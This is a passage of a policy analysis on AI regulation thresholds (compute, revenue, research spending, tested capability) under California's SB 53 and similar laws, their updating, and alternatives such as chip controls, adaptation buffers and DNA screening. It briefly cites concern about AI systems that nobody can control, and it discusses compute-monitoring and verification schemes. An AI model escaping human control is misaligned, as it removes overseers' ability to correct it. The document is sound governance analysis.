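| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, if affiliates count | Hardly | Fairly well |
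| Company research spending | Yes | Depends on accounting | Loosely, but covers a company's small models | Fairly well |
| Tested capability | No | No, if developers do the testing | Yes, if the tests are good | No |

Compute and revenue thresholds complement each other, because revenue works worst where compute works best. Spending is the most useful measure to add, because it can cover a rich company that sells nothing. How precise a threshold needs to be also depends on what the law requires of the developers it covers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for AEI, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a law covers a harmless model by mistake, it does little harm when the developer only has to publish a page of basic facts, but much more when the law requires outside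 audits or delayed releases.

### Who is covered and who escapes?

Four developers show how the measures differ in practice.

A leading US laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is above every threshold, but the compute figure is hard to document. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's list of notable models had only three above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). None came from Anthropic or Google, most likely because neither company publishes enough for a confident estimate. Developers can easily calculate their own training compute, but outsiders can't easily check it, and SB 53 calls for definitions that outsiders can check.

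The best Chinese open-weight models are probably below the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took just under 10^25 operations to pre-train, about a tenth of the threshold. There seems to be no good public estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did V4-Pro, the model would have to use about 500 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 18%, on each token to reach the threshold. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used about 3%. At that share, Kimi K3's pre-training would have taken around 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and post-training would have to increase the total almost sixfold to reach the threshold. The laws' revenue test applies only once a developer passes the compute threshold, so if these models are below it, Moonshot's and DeepSeek's sales make no difference.

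Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells nothing. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $444 million at the November price. It is a frontier developer in all three states but not a large one. If it keeps the model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish the basic report, because only a release triggers that requirement. It also doesn't have to provide a framework or summaries of internal risk. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but in most cases that means somebody has already been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. The original RAISE Act would have treated this laboratory as a large developer.

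The last developer is a small team that spends $10,000 on fine-tuning a downloaded model. If the original model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as most open-weight models were, the result isn't a frontier model. If it was trained with more, the fine-tuned copy probably is one, because the original training run counts toward the total. But California and New York don't treat the team as a frontier developer, since it hasn't used that much compute itself. The engrossed Illinois text is less explicit, though a court would probably read it the same way.

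| Developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | $1 billion research spending | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese open-weight laboratory | Probably not | Probably not | Only with proof of distillation and $100 million of such training | Unclear | Yes, for the best models |
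| Funded laboratory without revenue | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If its model is dangerous |
| Small team fine-tuning a download | No | No | No | No | If its model is dangerous |

A threshold of $100 million per training run would currently give the same answers as the compute threshold.

A revenue threshold misses laboratories without revenue, but this is the easiest omission to correct. A legislature could define a large frontier developer as one with either $500 million in revenue or a certain amount of annual research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention combined conditions of this kind. The change would burden few real startups, because few spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

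Tested capability is the only measure that covers the best Chinese models with any confidence. Anyone can run the tests once the weights are public, but by then the state can no longer influence the release. Capability is also the only measure that applies to the small team, but the state would have to find the team before testing its model. SB 53's findings acknowledge the omission, stating that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

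## How high should the threshold be, and how should it move?

The 10^26 FLOP threshold in the state laws first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, although nobody had found a particular hazard at that size. According to *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration picked it because it was higher than the training compute of any publicly known model, at about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

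A legislature that wants a better-founded threshold has to weigh two errors. The law will miss dangerous models if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, the law will burden developers of harmless models and cover developers who will ignore it. Heim and Koessler think nobody knows enough about the risk at each level of compute to avoid both errors. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, would rather err on the side of safety. Writing about risk thresholds in general, they recommend a margin for uncertainty and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

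That is sensible advice when covering a harmless model costs little. But a low threshold adds no safety if the developers it brings in don't comply, which was Calvin's point about the $10,000 model. His point can go into the calculation as a weight:

harm prevented = developers covered × expected harm from each × share who comply × reduction in harm when one complies

Developers who comply pay for compliance, and the state pays to find and supervise every developer the law covers, including those who don't comply.

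### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. Each row shows only the developers that the law adds when the threshold falls to that level from the one above. In this example, complying with the law halves the expected harm from a developer's models, and the state spends $20,000 a year on each developer the law covers.

| Threshold (training cost) | Developers added | Expected yearly harm from each | Share who comply | Yearly cost of complying | Harm prevented | Total cost |
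|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 | $200 million | 95% | $20 million | $475 million | $95 million |
| $100 million | 20 | $40 million | 80% | $5 million | $320 million | $80 million |
| $10 million | 100 | $5 million | 50% | $1 million | $125 million | $52 million |
| $100,000 | 3,000 | $100,000 | 15% | $100,000 | $22.5 million | $105 million |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | $2,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $500,000 | $1.01 billion |

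Lowering the threshold from $100 million to $10 million here prevents $125 million of harm a year at a cost of $52 million, a net gain of $73 million. Lowering it further, to $100,000, costs more than it saves, so $10 million is the best of the five thresholds.

The bottom row assumes that very cheap models are nearly harmless, which isn't what Calvin had in mind. If each of the 50,000 developers instead caused $500,000 of expected harm a year, the total would be $25 billion. With 1% compliance, the law would prevent $125 million of that harm and cost about $1 billion. With full compliance, it would prevent $12.5 billion and cost $2 billion. Under these assumptions, the $10,000 threshold fails only because so few developers comply.

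Higher up the table, the compliance rate has less effect on which threshold is best. A developer that ignores the law prevents no harm but also spends nothing on complying, so lower compliance reduces both the benefit and most of the cost. If the share of developers who comply were a tenth as large in every row, $10 million would still be the best of the five thresholds, though the law would do only a tenth as much good.

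The expected harm matters far more. If it were ten times smaller in every row, even the $1 billion threshold would cost twice as much as it saved. If it were ten times larger, the best threshold would be $100,000. Nobody can estimate this harm to within a factor of ten, so a legislature can't use these results to choose a threshold. The calculation does show that evidence about danger would be more useful than better estimates of compliance.

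SB 53 is partly meant to produce such evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* points out that without it, acting early may entrench bad policy and acting late may leave people exposed. But only companies above the threshold have to report under SB 53. Their reports could show that models trained with 10^26 FLOP are harmless and that the threshold should rise. They are less likely to show that it should fall, because that depends on models the law doesn't cover.

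The example also makes low thresholds look somewhat better than they are, because it ignores the chance that one developer will undo the others' precautions by publishing a dangerous model's weights.

Any threshold also gives companies near it a reason to stay below. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" at 10^26 operations and at $500 million in revenue. SB 53's duties are light enough that few companies would train a weaker model or turn away customers to avoid them. The incentive would be stronger if the law required outside audits or permission to release a model.

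### Why regulators feel pressure in both directions

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a federal agency that would approve AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need the agency's permission to start any training run above a high compute threshold and a certificate to release the model. The agency would soon have reason to lower the threshold, because better methods would let developers reach the same dangerous abilities with smaller runs. It would also have reason to raise it, since cheaper chips would let more companies afford runs above the threshold and the agency's staff could examine only so many models.

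Staff would also be scarce. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9% of all doctorate holders.

The report projects that the cost of matching the ability of a 10^26 FLOP model would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A single data-centre chip costs about $30,000, so the report warns that unless the agency raised its threshold, it would end up regulating anyone with a few chips.

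This conclusion doesn't follow for a fixed compute threshold. The $1 million is the price of reaching the same ability with better methods and a much smaller training run, which a threshold of 10^26 operations wouldn't cover. The agency would have to deal with owners of a few chips only if it kept lowering the threshold to cover new models with that ability.

The projection comes from CNAS, which calculated the effects of hardware and methods separately. For hardware, it assumed that compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which alone would cut the cost of 10^26 operations from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029. For methods, it assumed that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations to about $10 million in 2026 and under $1 million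 in 2028.

Almost three years later, the hardware assumption looks wrong. On CNAS's trend, 10^26 operations should now cost about $60 million in 2022 dollars, but at the B300's November index price they cost $222 million. CNAS also projected that a model would first be trained with that much compute in early 2024, but warned that the date depended on the plans of a few laboratories. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first such model.

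Training methods may have improved faster than CNAS assumed, since several later estimates are of sixfold or tenfold improvement a year. If hardware got no cheaper, the compute needed would have to fall 222-fold between 2024 and 2028, or about 3.9-fold a year, to cut the training cost from $222 million to $1 million. That rate is well within the published range, so the forecast for 2028 could still come true through better methods alone.

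A shorter-range projection seems to have overestimated how fast costs would fall. CNAS expected a model equal to GPT-4 to cost $250,000 to train by 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of replicating a 2023 model that originally cost about as much as GPT-4 in the single-digit millions of dollars, at least four times as much as CNAS projected.

*Certified Safe* suggests that the agency could raise the threshold, have the power to move it either way, or divide models into tiers with heavier duties at higher levels of compute. Tiers help most directly, because a lower tier could require only a one-page notice, which the state can read much faster than it can certify a model. Both of SB 53's tiers begin at 10^26 operations, so neither covers a model trained with fewer. A state could add a third tier at 10^25 that required only a notice.

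The extra work would probably be manageable at that level. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 operations, and 33 publicly disclosed models probably trained with more than 10^25. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 would therefore have covered roughly ten times as many known models. The true increase would have been larger, because lists like these miss many small models.

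### What happens if nobody changes the threshold

A fixed threshold covers a different set of models each year. The next table compares a fixed limit of 10^26 operations with a fixed limit of $222 million, the current cost of such a run. It assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that compute per dollar improves, as before, at the rate CNAS used. The second and third columns measure a model's ability by the number of operations needed to reach it with today's methods.

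| Years from now | Ability allowed below 10^26 FLOP | Ability allowed below $222 million | Threshold that still catches today's 10^26 model | Cost of a run at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 FLOP | $222 million |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $13 million |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 3.0 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $730,000 |

Under the fixed operation count, a developer could within four years train a model that is, measured this way, 81 times today's threshold without taking on any duties. Under the dollar limit, the figure would be about 300 times. If chip rents kept rising instead, the dollar limit would be the stricter of the two. The effect of a dollar limit therefore depends on the chip market as well as on the pace of research.

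Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly complains that SB 53's static threshold will miss powerful new models trained with less compute while still flagging older, inefficient ones. Missing powerful models is the more serious problem, because a developer that releases an inefficient model above the threshold has to publish a few pages, which it can easily afford after spending $222 million.

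CNAS sees an argument for leaving the number alone. It projected that the largest models would reach 10^28 operations in the late 2020s. A rival using only 10^26 operations would then need about five more years of better methods to match them. Until then, anybody who trained a copy from scratch would have to cross the threshold. In general, the delay in years is

log(compute of the original model ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

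If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, the abilities of a model trained with 10^28 operations can be reproduced below a 10^26 threshold after 2.6 years. If it falls tenfold a year, this takes two years. The delay lengthens as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow fourfold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, the delay will be about 15 months longer for each year's largest models than for the previous year's. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering old abilities but covers new ones for longer.

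This defence works only against developers who start from scratch. Within five months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, and it was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers who can train on a stronger model's answers, or who train intensively for one skill, can get below the threshold much sooner than the formula implies.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers over time. The law firm Orrick warned clients in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross SB 53's threshold as computing improves and investment continues. Chip rental prices have risen, so investment is now the main cause. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

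### How many models would each threshold cover?

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated how many models would exceed a given threshold. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip performance and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest much as they had been since 2010. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used the same historical data and a similar method.

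| Count or forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close to each other, but the public record has too many gaps to check them well. Epoch AI's list had three models above 10^26 in May 2026, far fewer than either forecast predicts, though the true number is probably higher. When companies give no details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

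The estimates have also changed. In mid-2025 the two models estimated to be above 10^26 were Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude was marked as speculative. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold. By May 2026 the estimates placed GPT-4.5 above the threshold and no Anthropic model above it. A state relying on outside estimates could easily misclassify a company, so it needs the companies' own figures.

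The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A law like SB 53 lets a company with ten frontier models write one safety framework for all of them, so it would strain an agency much less than a law that required the agency to certify every model.

A training run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million at the November price. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, that threshold would cover about three times as many models as a threshold of 10^26 at the end of 2026, and twice as many at the end of 2028.

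The lower threshold also changes which models a law covers. The compute used to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell just short of the EU's threshold. But as Heim and Koessler note, the EU's AI Act suggests counting post-training and synthetic data generation too. An extra 3% of compute would bring V4-Pro under the European rules but leave it far below California's threshold. Kimi K3 would probably exceed the EU's threshold on pre-training alone. So a threshold of 10^25 can cover the best Chinese open-weight models, though that helps only if their developers respond to the law.

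### Ways to update the threshold

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) argues that a compute threshold should always come with a mechanism for updating it. To choose that mechanism, a legislature first has to decide what the threshold is for. If it wants to keep catching a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as training methods improve. If it wants to watch whichever models are the most advanced, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. CNAS suggests waiting for evidence about whether models trained with 10^26 operations are dangerous. If they are, the threshold may need to fall. If they are harmless, or society learns to protect itself against them, their spread may do no harm.

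**Reports to the legislature.** California has chosen the slowest method. From 2027, the Department of Technology will review the law's definitions each year and report to the legislature, which alone can change them. If the department recommended a lower threshold in January 2027, a bill could pass that autumn and take effect in January 2028. By then, the compute needed for the same ability would have fallen threefold, or tenfold at the faster rate. Reason Foundation doubts that the department will always be able to persuade legislators. Each bill would also give companies another chance to lobby, as they did over SB 53 in 2025. The advantages are that elected legislators decide whom the law burdens and that developers get plenty of notice.

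A legislature could let an agency adjust the threshold. An agency can act faster than a legislature and employ people who follow the research. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, and the European Commission can already move the EU's threshold up or down without a new law. But an agency with a broad mandate could gradually extend the law to companies that the legislature had promised to exempt. The legislature could limit this risk by setting a range, for example 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and requiring the agency to publish its evidence and allow time for comment before each change.

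**Automatic formulas.** A statute could lower the threshold by a fixed proportion every year, which would be predictable and need no further decisions. But the right rate is hard to choose. Suppose a law starts at 10^26 operations and divides the threshold by three each year. After three years it is 3.7 × 10^24. If methods improved tenfold a year, that threshold would be 37 times too high to catch models at the original level of ability. If they improved only 1.57-fold a year, the rate in Patel and Han's small experiments, the threshold would be seven times too low.

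SB 1047's April 2024 text compared each model with a 2024 training run, so it didn't have to choose a rate. Heim and Koessler discuss a similar measure, effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for better methods. They consider it a better guide to risk than the raw count but much harder to measure. A company that disagreed with the state about the adjustment might not know whether the law applied to it.

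The law could set its threshold relative to the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. Kumar and Manning forecast that thresholds defined this way would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so the state would know roughly how much work to expect. But the level of ability that a developer could reach without any duties would rise along with the largest runs. If those runs grew fourfold a year and methods improved threefold, that level would rise 12-fold a year. A dangerous model would no longer be covered once somebody completed a training run more than ten times larger.

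Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest training runs, which are usually secret. The largest on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10^25, less than half of California's present threshold. If another company had privately trained a model with ten times as much compute as Grok-3, the correct threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^26, and nobody outside that company would have known.

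| Method | Speed | Can a developer predict it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, then new legislation | A year or more | Yes | Always behind the research |
| Agency rule within set limits | Months | Fairly well | Needs expert staff and a clear aim |
| Fixed yearly reduction | Automatic | Yes | Depends on guessing the rate |
| Adjustment for better methods | Automatic in principle | Poorly | Hard to measure |
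| Fraction of the largest run | Automatic | Poorly | Allows more ability every year |

An agency with limited powers seems the best of these options for a state that wants to keep covering models with the same abilities. The agency can respond to evidence, and the limits on its powers protect small developers from a sudden change in whom the law covers. California could start by passing a law that gives the Department of Technology's recommendation legal effect unless the legislature votes it down within a few months. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, however, a court might treat a lower state threshold as one of the new obligations the bill forbids.

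Delay also does more harm when a threshold should fall than when it should rise. If California keeps its threshold too low for a year, some companies write unnecessary reports, and the state can excuse them the following year. But while the threshold is too high, a developer may publish a dangerous model without having to assess it first, and lowering the threshold afterwards won't recall the copies. The law could therefore let an agency lower the threshold quickly on preliminary evidence, for light duties such as notices and tests, but set a higher standard of proof for raising it. Lowering the threshold only makes sense down to the point where developers still respond to the law. In the worked example that point lay somewhere between $10 million and $100,000, but real figures could put it elsewhere.

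## What can be done about dangerous models that are cheap to make?

Lowering a threshold does not constrain developers who have no reason to obey the law. A government can still act on the chips they use, the companies that run or distribute their models, the materials an attacker has to buy, or the systems an attacker wants to damage. Some researchers would go further and stop dangerous models from becoming cheap to make, which is the most ambitious option and the one a state is least able to carry out.

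### Keep dangerous models expensive

In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Peter Barnett sets out a plan for dealing with dangerous models that are cheap to make. He wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI development in case they later decide they must, but he doesn't call for an immediate halt. Under the plan, countries would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move every AI cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they end up there. They would also inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

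Controls have to start before training because a finished model is much harder to contain. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training also leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them have been deleted.

As training takes less compute, dangerous runs will eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor, which undermines the plan. Suppose governments didn't monitor clusters of eight B300s. At 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster performs about 2.3 × 10^23 operations in a year, or 1/440 of 10^26. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a year on that cluster will be enough to match today's 10^26 FLOP model in about five and a half years. If it falls tenfold a year, that will take 2.6 years. A single consumer chip that sustained 10^14 operations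 a second would be enough about four years later at the slower rate, or two years later at the faster one. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably fail at that point because inspectors can't search every gaming computer.

Barnett would therefore restrict research as well. If restraint had to last more than a few months, governments would need to limit work that makes general AI more capable for the same compute, or that lets scattered clusters train one model together. They could keep track of the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett concedes that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that the restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. The restrictions would also hurt everyone else, since the methods that make a dangerous model cheaper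 usually make harmless ones cheaper too.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects that nonproliferation regimes are enormously expensive. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. Large training runs have a similar physical bottleneck, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. The objection is therefore stronger against controlling small runs than large ones.

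Verification is another weak point. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or limit the use of chips. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but tamper-resistant meters that count operations on the chip are not. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even the fastest schedule would take five and a half years. By then, at threefold annual progress, the eight-chip cluster would already be sufficient.

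Barnett accepts that world leaders would be unlikely to agree to intrusive inspections today, but he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. For now he recommends cheaper steps, such as building location tracking into new chips and selling small customers cloud access instead of hardware.

A US state can do very little of this. Export controls are a federal matter, and the Constitution bars states from making treaties. A state ban on efficiency research would mostly drive researchers out of the state, and it would face a First Amendment challenge. States can contribute information, however. Barnett wants developers to report serious incidents, their stocks of chips and their models' capabilities, with protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 already provides part of that for frontier developers.

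### Use the delay

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that trying to keep dangerous models scarce indefinitely is a mistake. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that advanced AI may help terrorists release new pathogens or attack power grids, and that society isn't ready for this. But she thinks a government that seriously tried to keep such models from everyone dangerous would fail, and would take away a good deal of freedom in the attempt.

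Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. A government that wants to watch the most advanced models can concentrate on a few huge clusters, and export controls may help, but one that wants to stop people from getting help with smallpox has to control every model capable of giving it, including old ones. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Officials could begin by guarding enrichment plants, but because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

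Toner proposes treating the time between the first dangerous model and its widely available successors as an "adaptation buffer", during which society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying open releases. She also wants better forecasts, including trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological weapons, so that defenders can start preparing earlier.

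Toner and Barnett both value delay, so on misuse they differ mainly about how long the delay can last. They disagree more about which dangers matter. Barnett also wants to prevent AI systems that nobody can control, which Toner explicitly excludes from her argument. Strengthening defenses while few people have a model makes sense against people who would misuse it, but it is much less clear what preparation would work against a system more capable than the people preparing.

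Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, explain where preparation can reduce harm. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. After a capability has spread, somebody still has to use it, the attempt has to succeed, and the success has to do damage. In simplified form:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

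Bernardi and colleagues divide the measures that reduce the three factors into avoidance, defence and remedy. Halving each factor cuts the expected harm to an eighth. But if cheap models also increase the number of attempts tenfold, the expected harm ends up 25% higher than at the start, so adaptation has to keep pace with the spread of the models.

#### A water utility

Defenders had four to five months between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the arrival of a downloadable model that could build exploits about as well. A state could use such a period to prepare its water utilities. In the first weeks, each utility would list the equipment that attackers can reach from the internet, disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online and install the available fixes. It would then separate the pumps' control system from the office network, so that a stolen email password no longer gives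 access to the pumps. These steps are defence, while remedy would mean storing spare parts and practising how to run the plant by hand.

Better software could also help. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes systems that learn normal patterns of activity and react to departures from them. Toner wants developers to build the best models' abilities into widely used security products before attackers have the same abilities.

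Most of this is within a state's power, since states and cities oversee or own many utilities and can pay for the work. But they depend on the federal government for warnings about attacks elsewhere. A 2015 federal law protects companies that share information about digital threats, but as of November it was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

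Five months is little time even for a utility that starts immediately. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to this with GLM-5.3, which it built on a base model that was already public.

#### An engineered virus

Biological defences take longer to build. A state can stockpile protective masks and expand disease monitoring within months. Vaccines and antiviral drugs that act against many viruses at once take years to develop, and the federal government would have to pay for most of that work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that defending against an engineered virus would take several years at best, whereas a sufficiently capable model might help somebody weaponise one quickly.

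If he is right, a buffer of a few months is useful in biology only if preparation began long before. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens. She suggested, among other measures, screening DNA orders, which California made compulsory the following year.

### Control what an attacker needs

Anyone who wants to train, run or misuse a model depends on other companies for some of what they need. Those companies are often easier to find than the developer and have more to lose.

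Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. They could use these records to spot a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 31 million chip-hours on B300s. A $10,000 model wouldn't stand out, because at November prices that money rents an eight-chip server for about a week, as thousands of ordinary customers do. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, at least where customers aren't trying to hide it. But a provider that knows a customer is training a model still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

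President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports about clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 44,000 B300s. The order also required providers to check the identity of foreign customers. A state could require data centres within its borders to make similar checks, which might help investigators after an attack. Customers could avoid these checks by renting in another state or dividing the work among several providers, so effective checks would need federal rules and cooperation from other countries.

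**Model hosts** that offer weights for download can remove a file, but not the copies people already have. Hosts that run open models for paying customers can do more, because they see the requests and can refuse or report the dangerous ones. As long as the best open models need eight or more data-centre chips, many attackers will have to use such a host or rent the chips themselves. Once an equally dangerous model fits on a home computer, hosts lose that control. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that local models already make it impossible to detect misuse or check how people use them.

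A state could regulate the companies that run models for its residents, within the limits of free speech and federal law. The federal government can act more drastically. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, and that the company switched both off worldwide because it couldn't practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service.

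Screening by DNA suppliers is the best example of a control that doesn't depend on the model. A designer who wants to build a virus from a computer file usually has to order its genetic material or make it on a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This works equally well whether the customer got advice from a $100 million model, a $10,000 one or a textbook.

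California passed a DNA synthesis screening law on September 30, 2026. The law, *AB 1864* (GovBuddy, 2026), forbids companies from making synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in California, or selling them to customers there, unless they follow a federal screening framework from September 2024 and publicly attest that they do. The law makes every "should" in the framework compulsory. Framework provisions that start in October 2026 or later don't apply under the law until October 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year.

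The White House replaced the 2024 framework five weeks after California adopted it. The new federal policy is stricter in most respects but covers fewer buyers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains.

| | California's AB 1864 | Federal policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Suppliers that produce in California or sell there | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, who must buy from certified suppliers |
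| Orders from private buyers | Covered | Not covered |
| Standard | The 2024 framework | Screening of every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA |
| Who checks | The supplier attests to its own compliance | A federal standards agency tests screening software and suppliers |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000 a day | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |

AB 1864 rules out automatic updates, so California's companies must follow the 2024 version until the legislature amends the law. A supplier that serves both markets may have to show it meets two standards. A private laboratory in San Diego that takes no federal money is outside the federal policy, but its suppliers must comply with California's law.

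California took several attempts to get this far. The governor vetoed an earlier bill on gene synthesis in October 2021, according to LegiScan's *CA AB70*. A 2022 law produced only purchasing advice for public universities, the University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products* shows. In New York, Senator Michael Gianaris introduced a bill covering synthesis companies and equipment makers in February 2026, and it had reached the Senate calendar by May 20, according to FastDemocracy's *S 9279* (2026).

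The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* credits California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state rules is easy to avoid. A buyer in Nevada can order from a supplier that neither produces in California nor sells there. But suppliers that make DNA in California must screen orders from everywhere, and suppliers elsewhere that sell to Californians may find it simpler to screen every customer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect abroad if access to the whole US market depends on screening. Calvin hoped the same market pressure would make AI developers comply. It should work better on DNA suppliers because they have to deliver a physical product to a paying customer.

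Only Congress can pass a law that covers the whole country. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative hopes Congress will combine the Senate and House bills and pass a law early in 2027.

Screening can't stop every attack. Somebody could get a pathogen by other means, or use a benchtop machine to avoid commercial suppliers. The new federal policy is meant to close the second gap by requiring these machines to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. That requirement, too, applies only to laboratories with federal funding.

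### Punish harmful use

A law can also forbid harmful acts, whatever model the offender used. States already punish fraud and computer intrusion this way, and Minnesota took the same approach when it banned AI tools that make people in photographs appear nude. Such a law doesn't require anyone to count training operations or decide in advance which models are dangerous, and it doesn't restrict researchers who do no harm.

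The main difficulty with punishment is finding the offender. A person who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with an AI company, and one who attacks from abroad may never face an American court. Bernardi and colleagues classify punishment as a form of avoidance because it mainly helps by discouraging the next attempt. It is therefore useful against people who want money, but probably much less useful against people prepared to die in an attack.

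Negligence law can also adapt to cheap models without any new law or threshold, because the care it requires rises with the danger. Under a well-known test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a water utility could spend $300,000 a year on security to cut the yearly chance of a $50 million disaster from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year, so a court using this test wouldn't require the spending. If cheap hacking models doubled both chances, the same spending would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, and the utility would be negligent if it didn't pay.

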